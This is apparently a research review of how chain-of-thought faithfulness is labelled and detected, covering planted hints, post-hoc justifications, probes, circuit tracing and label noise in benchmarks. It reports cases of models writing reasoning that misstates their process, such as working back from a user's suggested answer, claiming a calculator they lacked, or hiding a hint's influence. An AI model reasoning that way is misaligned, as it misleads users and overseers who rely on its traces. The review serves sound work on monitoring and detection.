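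Nisbett and Wilson objected that when people correctly report the reasons for their choices, the report may just be a plausible guess. Random weights deal with this objection, because nobody would guess that Macbeth dislikes space. Random weights also make false reports clear to label. If a model reports that floor area matters most, but its choices barely depend on floor area, the report is wrong however sensible it sounds.

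The reported weights have a correlation of 0.54 with the weights in use, so they account for only about 29% of the variation in them. Some of the unexplained variation may come from estimation error, since five weights can be estimated only roughly from 50 choices. When the models were also trained on correct reports for half of the people, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

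This extra training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. That is some evidence that planted preferences resemble a model's own, at least in how the model reports them.

These weights are seriously limited as labels for traces because they describe a model's choices in general, and a particular choice may have depended on something else. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models for weights directly and did not examine traces. They leave open whether the models introspected at all, because learning to make the choices may have separately taught the models to give matching reports.

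### Justifying a supplied answer

The simplest way to plant a cause is to give a model the answer and tell it to write a justification. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) did this with mathematics problems and seven open models. For the genuine traces, a model solved a problem step by step, and the researchers kept the trace if the answer was right. For the post-hoc traces, they gave the same model the correct answer and told it to justify it. Both kinds of trace end in the correct answer, so a detector can't separate them by recognising errors.

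The researchers removed the instruction, ran each question and trace through the model again, and trained probes on the activations. The probes separated the two kinds of trace better than chance in all seven models, most easily in ordinary chat models and least easily in models trained to imitate a reasoning model. Simple features of the text separated the traces little better than chance for five of the seven.

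These labels assume that a model solving a problem didn't settle on the answer before it wrote the steps, and that a model justifying an answer didn't also solve the problem. The second assumption is as doubtful here as it was for the puzzles Liu and colleagues used, because the models could solve many of the same problems unaided.

The probes can't test either assumption. Because the instruction had been removed, the activations depended only on the question and the text, so two identical traces for the same question would have produced identical activations even if their causes differed. The probes must have used differences in how the models write when they justify a given answer and when they solve the problem. This doesn't establish whether such justifications resemble confabulations that arise without an instruction.

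Liu and colleagues also trained a version of their puzzle-solving model with a more certain label. Its training data paired questions with worked solutions to a different kind of puzzle, so a question about swapping digits came with a calculation about calendar dates. Those steps clearly can't explain the answer. But any reader would notice the mismatch, so flagging it would be little evidence of a detector's ability.

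Training a cause into a model can change the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers usually check only whether the model shows the intended behaviour. They recommend also checking that the model keeps its general abilities and that its traces and activations still look natural.

One study compared training methods on models with planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, kept the model closer to the original than training it to imitate examples did. Liu and colleagues used imitation, so a detector tested on their models might partly be detecting side effects of the training.

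Even with a planted cause, someone has to decide whether a trace misstates it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reported that human and judge labels for invented stories agreed with a kappa of only 0.59.

### Tracing the computation

Anthropic's examples of true and false accounts of arithmetic come from a longer study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the output. Because the graph describes only the approximation, they tested it by suppressing features in the real model and checking whether its output changed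 as expected.

They compared three traces.

| Problem | What the trace presents | What the researchers found | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | A calculation | The model calculated the square root of 64 | Faithful |
| The cosine of 23423 | A result from a calculator | No sign of a calculation | Made up without regard for truth |
| The same cosine, with a user's suggested final answer | A calculation | The model worked back from the suggestion | Motivated reasoning |

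The evidence is strongest for the motivated trace. The problem required the model to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had suggested 4 as the final answer. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the trace ended at the new suggestion each time. The model still calculated the root correctly when they varied the suggestion in the square-root problem.

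Grading would not have caught the shortcut. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place.

The evidence is weaker for the trace that mentions a calculator. The model had no calculator, so that claim is certainly false. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed one. For example, the model might have favoured digits that are common in cosines.

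According to the study, when the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model's schoolbook explanation is therefore partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the researchers found nothing like the carrying step. A single label for the whole explanation would hide this difference, so labeling each step would be more accurate.

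Circuit tracing can't yet supply enough labels for a test set. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published only a selection of these successes. Even in those cases, the method doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, so it can't show why the model used the suggested answer. The researchers also had a clear idea of what to look for in the arithmetic examples, which they wouldn't have with an ordinary trace.

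### Does an early answer make the reasoning idle?

Probes take much less work than circuit tracing, and researchers can apply them to thousands of outputs. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five small models to predict the final answer from activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning trace begins. The models answered questions with two options, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. AUROC measures how well a probe separates questions the model will answer "yes" from those it will answer "no". The last column averages the five models' changes in accuracy.

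| Task | AUROC before the trace | Accuracy gained with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1.2 points |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.81–0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues argue that the models often commit to an answer in advance, except in logical deduction, where they work out more of the answer in the trace. The sports results don't fit this neatly, because traces helped about as much there as in logic, yet the probes were considerably more accurate. Within the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its traces (24 points) and also had the most accurate early probe. A trace can therefore improve accuracy even when the answer was fairly predictable beforehand.

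The researchers also changed the traces of 50 correct answers for each model and task. When they replaced the trace with dots, at most 20% of the answers changed for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models seldom needed the trace. But when they substituted a misleading trace on the anachronism task, more than half of every model's answers changed, even though the early probes on that task were almost perfect. A misleading trace could therefore change an answer that was already available to the model.

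Early probes may also detect something other than a decision. When Cox and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. A model that notices something impossible in a sentence will probably go on to call it an anachronism, but an honest explanation would also begin with that observation.

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the researchers added that direction to the model's activations while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion it was being steered towards. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

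When an answer doesn't follow from the written steps, that is good evidence that something else produced it. The Messi trace is harder to label, because the steering might have produced the false premise, which then led to the answer. Cox and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote the answer, so the steering may have changed some answers directly. The same steering had little effect on the one reasoning model they tested.

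Much larger reasoning models also seem to settle easy questions early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, comparing probes with a judge model that read the trace so far and reported whether it had indicated an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could predict the final answer from the start of the trace, well before the judge could.

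On the harder GPQA questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and rose as the trace went on. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose at almost the same rate as the judge's. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the two rates was still about half as large as on MMLU, so a trace can lag behind the model's internal state even on hard questions.

Stopping the models once probe confidence was high cut the generated text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Much of the MMLU reasoning was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right. But backtracking and other second thoughts occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts. Boppana and colleagues take these second thoughts as signs of real uncertainty.

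*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after successively larger parts of the trace. The average probability rose in nearly all the models tested, and the paper concludes that the models were using their traces. But the average can rise even if many of a model's answers were already determined at the start, so it can't be used to label individual traces.

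A score for each trace doesn't solve the problem by itself. Liu and colleagues' "necessity" score compares the probability of the answer with the trace (*p*) and without it (*q*), as (ln *p* − ln *q*) / −(ln *p* + ln *q*). A trace that raises the probability from 5% to 50% scores 0.62, and one that raises it from 90% to 99% scores 0.83. A trace can therefore score as highly necessary even when the model would have given the same answer 90% of the time without it.

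A more basic reason not to treat early answers as confabulated is that a labeller needs to know how the model reached an answer as well as when. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses internal readouts to estimate when an answer becomes decodable, but does not attempt to recover the full reasoning circuit.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without writing any steps. Internally, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

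If the model had written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin before giving its answer, a probe might still have found the answer before the model wrote its first word. In that case, the model would have written the steps after reaching the answer, but they would still have described one of the routes by which it got there.

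## Do labels made in different ways identify the same outputs?

Researchers seldom give the same traces two kinds of label, but when they do, the labels often differ. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, many traces counted as unfaithful because they omitted a hint, yet passed other tests of faithfulness. Those other tests also gave different results from each other. Gemma 3 4B's traces did better on the test that replaced the whole trace with dots than on the test that made the model unlearn single steps, while the reverse was mostly true for the two Llama models.

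Even two measures from the same paper can be almost unrelated. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, recorded which internal features were active when a model answered a question directly and when it answered after a trace. They measured how closely the two sets of features matched, and how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the shared features. Of the cases above the median on the first measure, 54% were also above the median on the second, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

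The best-scoring detector can also change with the labels. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the same detectors on FaithCoT-Bench's annotated traces and on BonaFide, which contains 1,016 traces in which a model followed a misleading hint, labelled by whether the trace acknowledges the hint. With Qwen3-4B reading the traces, information gain, which measures how much the question helps predict the trace, had an AUROC of 0.847 on BonaFide but 0.516 to 0.692 on FaithCoT-Bench's four subjects. Early answering, which checks whether the answer changes if the trace stops early, was close to guessing on BonaFide (0.528) but reached 0.766 on FaithCoT-Bench's questions about misconceptions. The two sets also contain different questions and traces from different models, so the labels may not be the only cause.

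In the most detailed comparison so far, Angdembay and colleagues examined three kinds of label: those from FaithCoT-Bench's annotators, who read the traces; those from planted hints; and those from an instruction to justify a given answer.

### Wrong answers among the annotated traces

The public release of FaithCoT-Bench that they analysed has 1,303 traces with a full set of labels.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
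|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| **Wrong answer** | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (69%) have wrong answers. A rule that flags every wrong answer therefore looks like a fairly good detector of unfaithful traces, even though it doesn't use the reasoning at all.

AUROC compares every unfaithful trace with every faithful one. In 49% of these pairs, the unfaithful trace has a wrong answer and the faithful trace has a right one. In 9% the reverse is true, and in 42% both answers are right or both are wrong. The rule ranks the first group correctly, ranks the second incorrectly and ties on the third. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is about 0.70 (0.49 + 0.42 / 2).

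Angdembay and colleagues compared this rule with purpose-built metrics on 633 of the traces, all from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then scored each metric separately on right and wrong answers, so that no metric could do well just by recognising errors. The judge model's figures are for all 1,303 traces.

| What the score is based on | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
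| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing steps, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Shifts in the answer as the trace goes on, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Number of steps without support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Judge model | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

"Reversed" means the metric did worse than guessing when used as its designers intended, so in the table its high scores count as signs of unfaithfulness instead. No metric beat the rule about wrong answers, but the rule's lead over the reversed step-removal metric was too small to be statistically clear.

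On wrong answers, none of the metrics was detectably better than guessing, though the margins of error are wide enough that some could be modestly better, up to about 0.6 for step removal. Some of the success on right answers is also superficial, because the number of unsupported steps mostly reflects trace length. The proportion of unsupported steps was close to useless.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, saw the question, the options and the model's full response, but not the correct answer. It was the only method that clearly beat the rule, by 0.079 on the same traces. Its scores also predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684, so part of its overall result may come from noticing errors. But it also did better than guessing within each group, where it must have used something else.

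The judge's drop from 0.830 to 0.679 varies by subject. Its score hardly fell on algebra (0.905 to 0.880) but fell from 0.799 to 0.624 on logic. When each of the four models is scored separately, the judge gets between 0.60 and 0.66 on wrong answers, so 0.679 somewhat overstates how well it does within a single model. A monitor built on this judge would be least reliable on wrong answers, which account for most of the unfaithful traces in this release.

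### A metric that points the wrong way

The step-removal metric deletes one step at a time and measures how far the probability of the model's answer moves. For a trace of *T* steps and an answer *a*, the score is

(1/*T*) Σ |P(*a* | whole trace) − P(*a* | trace without step *i*)|.

A high score means that the answer depends on the steps, which should be a sign of faithfulness. As a measure of faithfulness, however, the metric had an AUROC of only 0.349. When one trace that annotators had labeled faithful was paired with one they had labeled unfaithful, the metric gave the unfaithful trace the higher score about 65% of the time. The reversal was stronger on right answers (0.333), while on wrong answers the metric was close to chance (0.470).

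Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can still reach the answer if any one step is deleted. If a model knows how to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, it will still answer 30 after someone deletes the line that gives the third side as 13, so the line counts as unimportant under the metric. If the model couldn't solve the problem, but chose its answer some other way and wrote steps to fit, those steps may be all that leads to 30, so deleting one changes the answer. The average scores fit this account. Faithful traces with right answers averaged 0.230, and the other three groups averaged between 0.371 and 0.405.

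Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) had already found the same problem in comparisons of whole models. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they studied a score that treats a model's reasoning as unfaithful if its answers stay the same without the trace. After they corrected for models' preference for certain answer positions, this unfaithfulness score rose almost in step with accuracy. They doubted that more accurate models reason less faithfully. Tests of this kind tend to label reasoning unfaithful when the answer is right, while FaithCoT-Bench's annotators marked far more traces unfaithful when the answer was wrong. The two kinds of label would therefore differ even if neither revealed much about how the model reached its answer.

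The reversal doesn't seem to come from a calculation error. FaithCoT-Bench released the metric's scores but not its code, so Angdembay and colleagues wrote their own version and tried it on 30 traces. Its scores correlated with the published ones at 0.71. They also found the reversal in traces that no annotator had labelled, where a hint had changed the model's answer. There the metric scored 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

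That second result supports the explanation more than it supports the annotators' labels. The genuine traces in this comparison came from problems the model had solved without help, so it should recover those answers easily. The metric may also be right about the hinted traces. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that steps can carry a hint's influence to the answer, and a trace with such steps should score high. The metric would then disagree with a label based on whether the trace omits the hint, because the two measure different things.

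### Labels that changed between versions

FaithCoT-Bench's release gives each trace a code from 1 to 4 for whether the answer was right and whether the trace was faithful. The documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues noticed this when they compared the models' stored answers with the reference answers, and the benchmark's maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. The error didn't affect the labels, but anyone who had trusted the documentation would have taken each group for the other and concluded that the judge does better on wrong answers.

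The labels had also changed since Shen and colleagues introduced the benchmark. Their paper reported 1,183 traces, and only 52% of the unfaithful ones had wrong answers. With those counts, flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful would give an AUROC of about 0.64 instead of 0.70.

The two versions have almost the same number of traces with right answers (790 and 789), but the number of those marked unfaithful fell from 185 to 107. If these are largely the same traces, about 78 of them, or one in ten, changed from unfaithful to faithful, which is a large revision for labels with a reported kappa of at least 0.81. The number of traces with wrong answers grew from 393 to 514, and the release's own software had found no readable final answer for 105 of the 514.

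Angdembay and colleagues regard the 69% figure as specific to one release and put more weight on their finding that detectors do worse on wrong answers. But the earlier labels are not public, so nobody can check whether the finding holds for those labels.

### Were the annotators swayed by wrong answers?

The annotators may have marked traces unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong partly because they knew it was wrong. Their instructions were to read the final answer but not to judge whether it was correct. But the benchmark's published examples list the correct answer directly below the model's, so annotators who saw the records in that form would have known which answers were wrong.

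Angdembay and colleagues concede that this is plausible and offer three replies. The difference between right and wrong answers stays the same when the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness replaces the four codes. The reversed metric also appears in the hinted traces, which involved no annotators and all end in right answers. And bias wouldn't explain why a probe can find a signal in the wrong answers when the metrics can't.

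The first reply is weak because the yes-or-no label matches the codes on 95.7% of traces, and any bias would probably affect both. The second reply shows that annotators didn't cause the metric's reversal, but it doesn't show whether they were biased.

The third is stronger evidence because it compares only wrong answers, so a probe can't succeed by recognising errors. On 144 wrong answers from Llama, a probe distinguished the traces annotators had labelled faithful from those they had labelled unfaithful with an AUROC of about 0.67. Its scores had almost no correlation with the judge's (0.05), and averaging the two worked better than using the judge's alone. The annotators' labels therefore reflect something that is detectable in Llama's activations and that this judge's scores mostly didn't capture. That might not be confabulation. If annotators were harsher on absurd answers than on near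 misses, for example, the probe might be detecting absurdity. The researchers found no clear signal of this kind in Qwen's wrong answers.

A measure that doesn't use annotators gives different results. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) had a language model identify the earlier steps that each step of a trace needs. They then compared the studied model's predictions when it saw all the earlier steps with its predictions when it saw only the needed ones. If the predictions differed, the model had relied on something that the written argument doesn't present as a reason. The unfaithfulness score is the share of the model's total reliance on earlier steps that is undisclosed in this way.

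They tested the score by giving models private information and telling them not to mention it. When they told Qwen3-30B that an expert endorsed its answer, the score of its final step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. When they supplied intermediate goals instead, the score of the whole trace rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that combine several facts, but by only about one percentage point on the mathematics problems. The score therefore rises when it should, though sometimes only slightly.

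The comparison of right and wrong answers uses Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a random right one, minus the chance that it has a lower score. Delta is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. For Qwen3-30B, delta is positive on some sets of questions and negative on others.

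| Questions | Score of the final step | Score of the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Harder mathematics | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Several facts | 0.25 | −0.18 |

For a yes-or-no label, Cliff's delta is the difference between the two shares. For the annotators' labels in FaithCoT-Bench, it is about 0.32 (45% minus 14%), which is larger than any of these values and has the same sign in both versions.

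The contrast shows that a measure of faithfulness doesn't have to be linked to wrong answers, but it doesn't prove that the annotators were biased, because the studies used different questions and mostly different models. With the newer score, final steps that scored higher came with less certain answers in every model and question set tested, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. A detector tested against labels from this score might therefore do well by recognising uncertainty, much as one tested against the annotators' labels might do well by recognising wrong answers.

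### Training on one label and testing on another

If two kinds of label identify the same property, a probe trained on one should work on the other. Angdembay and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their instructed traces were justifications a model wrote for an answer it had been given, alongside solutions it had worked out itself.

To make hint-induced traces, they first asked the models mathematics problems without hints. They then repeated the problems that a model got wrong, adding a line in which the user suggests the correct answer but admits to being unsure. They kept a trace if the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. This gave 185 hint-induced traces for Llama and 70 for Qwen, which they compared with 428 and 464 genuine traces from problems the models had solved unaided.

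Probes separated the hint-induced traces from the genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen. Some of this separation must come from problem difficulty, since one group consists of problems that the model at first failed to solve. Probes given only the question reached 0.646 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen.

The researchers then applied the probes to FaithCoT-Bench's annotated traces. The table shows the average AUROC of probes trained on each model layer.

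| Probe trained on | Tested on annotated traces with | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed traces | Wrong answers | 0.431 | – |
| Instructed traces | Right answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced traces | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| Hint-induced traces | Right answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

The only statistically clear result is 0.616, for Llama's hint-induced probes on wrong answers (*p* = 0.017, or 0.034 after correction for the two preplanned tests). Probes had separated the instructed traces from genuine solutions fairly well in these two models, with an AUROC of 0.739 for Llama and 0.809 for Qwen, but what they learned did not detectably help on the annotated traces. A detector trained on such data could score well in testing and still fail on other kinds of unfaithful trace.

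Two controls make the positive result more convincing. A probe trained on the same hint labels but given only the questions scored 0.413 on the annotated traces, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the transfer. A classifier that used the text of the traces scored 0.476. The activation probe apparently learned something from Llama's activations that neither control could detect.

But this result did not hold when the researchers made new hint-induced traces from logic questions. Llama's probes no longer transferred, while Qwen's now did, though weakly (0.553, *p* = 0.046 without correction for the number of tests). The failures to transfer are also uncertain, because Llama has only 26 unfaithful traces with right answers and Qwen has 48, too few to rule out a modest shared signal.

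The successful transfer is also odd because every hint-induced trace ends in a right answer, but the probe worked on traces that end in wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both cases the written reasoning didn't produce the answer that the model would have reached on its own. They say this is true of the hint-induced traces by construction but is only an interpretation of the annotated ones.

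Their own follow-up casts doubt on the first part. When they gave Llama the problems behind the hint-induced traces again without a hint, it solved 59% of them. It failed only 47 of the 185 problems on two further attempts without a hint. So in many cases the model could have reached the hinted answer alone, and its first failure was partly due to chance. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the answers could vary considerably between attempts.

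The 59% doesn't even show that the hint made right answers more likely. Problems that a model gets wrong once and right the next time tend to be ones it often solves, so a useless hint could have produced a similar figure. To measure the hint's effect, one would take every problem the model failed at first and compare how many it solves on a second attempt with and without the hint. The hint may still have had an influence, because a model that can solve a problem may nonetheless write its steps toward a suggested answer.

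However, chance switches probably don't explain the transfer. When the researchers kept only the 47 problems that Llama had repeatedly failed, the average AUROC on the annotated wrong answers was 0.596, close to the original 0.616. If the mislabelled traces explained the transfer, it should have fallen toward 0.5. With so few traces, the result was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.078).

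The annotators' labels may cover two different things. Probes trained on the annotated traces with wrong answers did little better than guessing on those with right answers, and vice versa, with averages between 0.52 and 0.57. Unfaithful reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and a justification of a right one may look alike to a reader but have little in common inside the model. Angdembay and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because small samples could produce the same result.

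In research on deception, probes trained on instructed examples can also detect spontaneous ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B while it followed instructions to deceive, then tested them on spontaneous deception, where the scenario gave the model only an incentive to deceive. The best of these probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on honest and on deceptive responses) of 89%, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% on instructed deception.

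The instructed examples were much less useful for distinguishing kinds of deception. Probes trained on them correctly identified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions. The yes-or-no probes may have transferred so well because every prompt in the study stated the relevant fact, and "deceptive" meant in both settings that the response hid or contradicted it. An instructed justification and a trace that an annotator finds suspicious may not share any such feature.

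## How do label errors limit what a detector can be shown to do?

Every labelling method produces some labels that are wrong even by its own definition. For example, a reader may overlook a sentence, or a model may change its answer by chance on the run that contains a hint. How much these errors damage a detector's score depends on how many there are, and even more on whether they are related to anything in the detector's input.

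### Errors unrelated to the detector's score

Let *a* be the share of outputs labelled confabulated that are actually genuine, and *b* the share labelled genuine that are confabulated. Let *A* be the detector's true AUROC. Suppose that, within each true class, the labeller's errors are independent of the detector's scores, so a mislabelled genuine output tends to score the same as any other genuine output.

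The observed AUROC compares a random output labelled confabulated with a random output labelled genuine. Such a pair can be any of four kinds.

| The output labelled confabulated is really | The output labelled genuine is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated | Genuine | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Genuine | Genuine | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
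| Confabulated | Confabulated | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| Genuine | Confabulated | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

Multiplying each share by its chance, adding the four products and simplifying gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the four shares are 72%, 18%, 8% and 2%. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to score 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.78. A perfect detector appears to score 0.85.

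Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved this relation for classifiers in general in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama obtained an equivalent one in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). Santilli and colleagues used the same four terms to analyze random grading errors.

The ranking of detectors stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, but the differences between their scores shrink. Detectors with true scores of 0.90 and 0.86 would appear at about 0.78 and 0.75, and a test set would need roughly twice as many outputs to show the difference as clearly. Under the formula, even a perfect detector would score only 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, which is 0.85 in the example. If a detector scores well above that, either the labels contain fewer errors than the researchers thought or the detector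 is reproducing some of the label errors.

F1, the measure used for FaithCoT-Bench, has no such guarantee. Menon and colleagues show that the balanced error rate (the average of the two classes' error rates) behaves like AUROC, and argue that few other measures do.

### When confabulation is rare

A labeller can be right 90% of the time and still produce a poor test set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are confabulated and the labeller labels 90% of each class correctly. It correctly flags 90 confabulated outputs and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 genuine ones. Half the "confabulated" labels are therefore wrong, and a perfect detector scores only about 0.74 against these labels. The table gives the results for the same labeller at other rates of confabulation.

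| Outputs really confabulated | Wrong "confabulated" labels (*a*) | Wrong "genuine" labels (*b*) | Score of a perfect detector | Score of a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 25% | 3.6% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.53 |

In Jeripity Venkata's study of misleading documents, only about 4% of the responses falsely credited the model's own knowledge, and about 40% of the automatic flags for such responses were wrong. Even if the automatic search had missed no such responses, a perfect detector would have scored only 0.80 against those flags.

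When confabulation is rare, false alarms lower a perfect detector's score more than missed confabulations do. If 10% of outputs are confabulated, and a labeller catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the genuine outputs, a perfect detector scores 0.74. Catching 99% of the confabulations would raise that only to 0.76, while cutting the false alarms to 1% would raise it to 0.95. The easiest improvement is therefore to have a second labeller check the flagged outputs. In a set of 1,000 outputs, an equally accurate second labeller would review 180 flags and keep 81 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, which raises the score to 0.94. This assumes that the two labellers' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if the same misleading sentence fools them both.

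### Errors that follow a cue the detector reads

The formula no longer holds if the labeller and the detector are influenced by the same irrelevant feature. Suppose that 100 outputs are confabulated and 100 are genuine, and half of each group is about medicine. The subject influences the labeller, which wrongly labels 20 genuine medical outputs "confabulated" and 20 confabulated outputs on other subjects "genuine". Now 70 of the 100 outputs labelled confabulated are medical, compared with 30 of the 100 labelled genuine.

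A detector that only recognises medical language has a true AUROC of 0.5, but it scores 0.70 against these labels. A perfect detector scores 0.80 against them. A detector that copies the labeller's verdicts, including the mistakes, scores 1, although its true AUROC is 0.80.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they judge a new test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80 of 100 infected people and the reference test detects 50. If the two tests miss people independently, the new test detects 40 of those 50, and researchers correctly estimate its sensitivity at 80%. If the tests tend to miss the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 48 of the 50 and appears to have a sensitivity of 96%, even though it still detects only 80 of the 100.

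Length is the best-documented shared cue in tests of hallucination detectors, but incomplete reference answers can create another. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field for which the only accepted answer is physics. Bernoulli also worked in mathematics, so a model can answer correctly and still be labelled "hallucinated". Such errors are concentrated in certain kinds of question, which a detector can learn to recognise.

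### An experiment with deliberately noisy labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong labels change detectors' scores. It introduced Trivia+, a set of 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions about supplied documents. Annotators marked whether the document supported each sentence, and an answer with any unsupported sentence counted as "unfaithful". The labels therefore concern faithfulness to a document, not to the model's process, but the lessons about label noise apply to both.

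The researchers selected questions on which one model's answer shared very little wording with the reference, to avoid a shortage of unfaithful answers. About 35% of the final answers were unfaithful. This selection could have given the detectors a cue, but their AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more and less overlap with the reference.

The researchers then compared the annotators' final labels with four noisier sets. A judge model produced the first set. For the second, the researchers restored selected annotators' labels wherever they differed from the final label, and for the third, they restored dissenting labels at random. For the fourth, they flipped 15% of the labels at random. The table shows the F1 of four detectors against each set.

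| Test labels | Judge with three examples | Judge with an optimised prompt | Consistency between samples | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' final labels | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
| Judge model's labels | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Selected annotators' dissent | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| Random dissenting labels | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.644 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.620 |

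The judge model's labels were 74.9% accurate, so they contained more errors than the randomly flipped ones, yet every detector scored higher against them. The two detectors that were variations on the judge's own prompt gained the most. The judge with three examples agreed with 93% of the judge model's labels but with 73.8% of the annotators' labels.

Random flips lowered agreement with the labels about as much as expected. If a detector is right 73.8% of the time and 15% of the labels flip, it should agree with about 66.7% of the new labels (0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15). The judge with three examples agreed with 65.6%.

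Labels based on annotators' dissent lowered the scores less than random flips did. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree mostly about hard cases, where the detectors also make mistakes, so some of the errors offset each other. A random flip is more likely to affect an easy answer that the detector got right.

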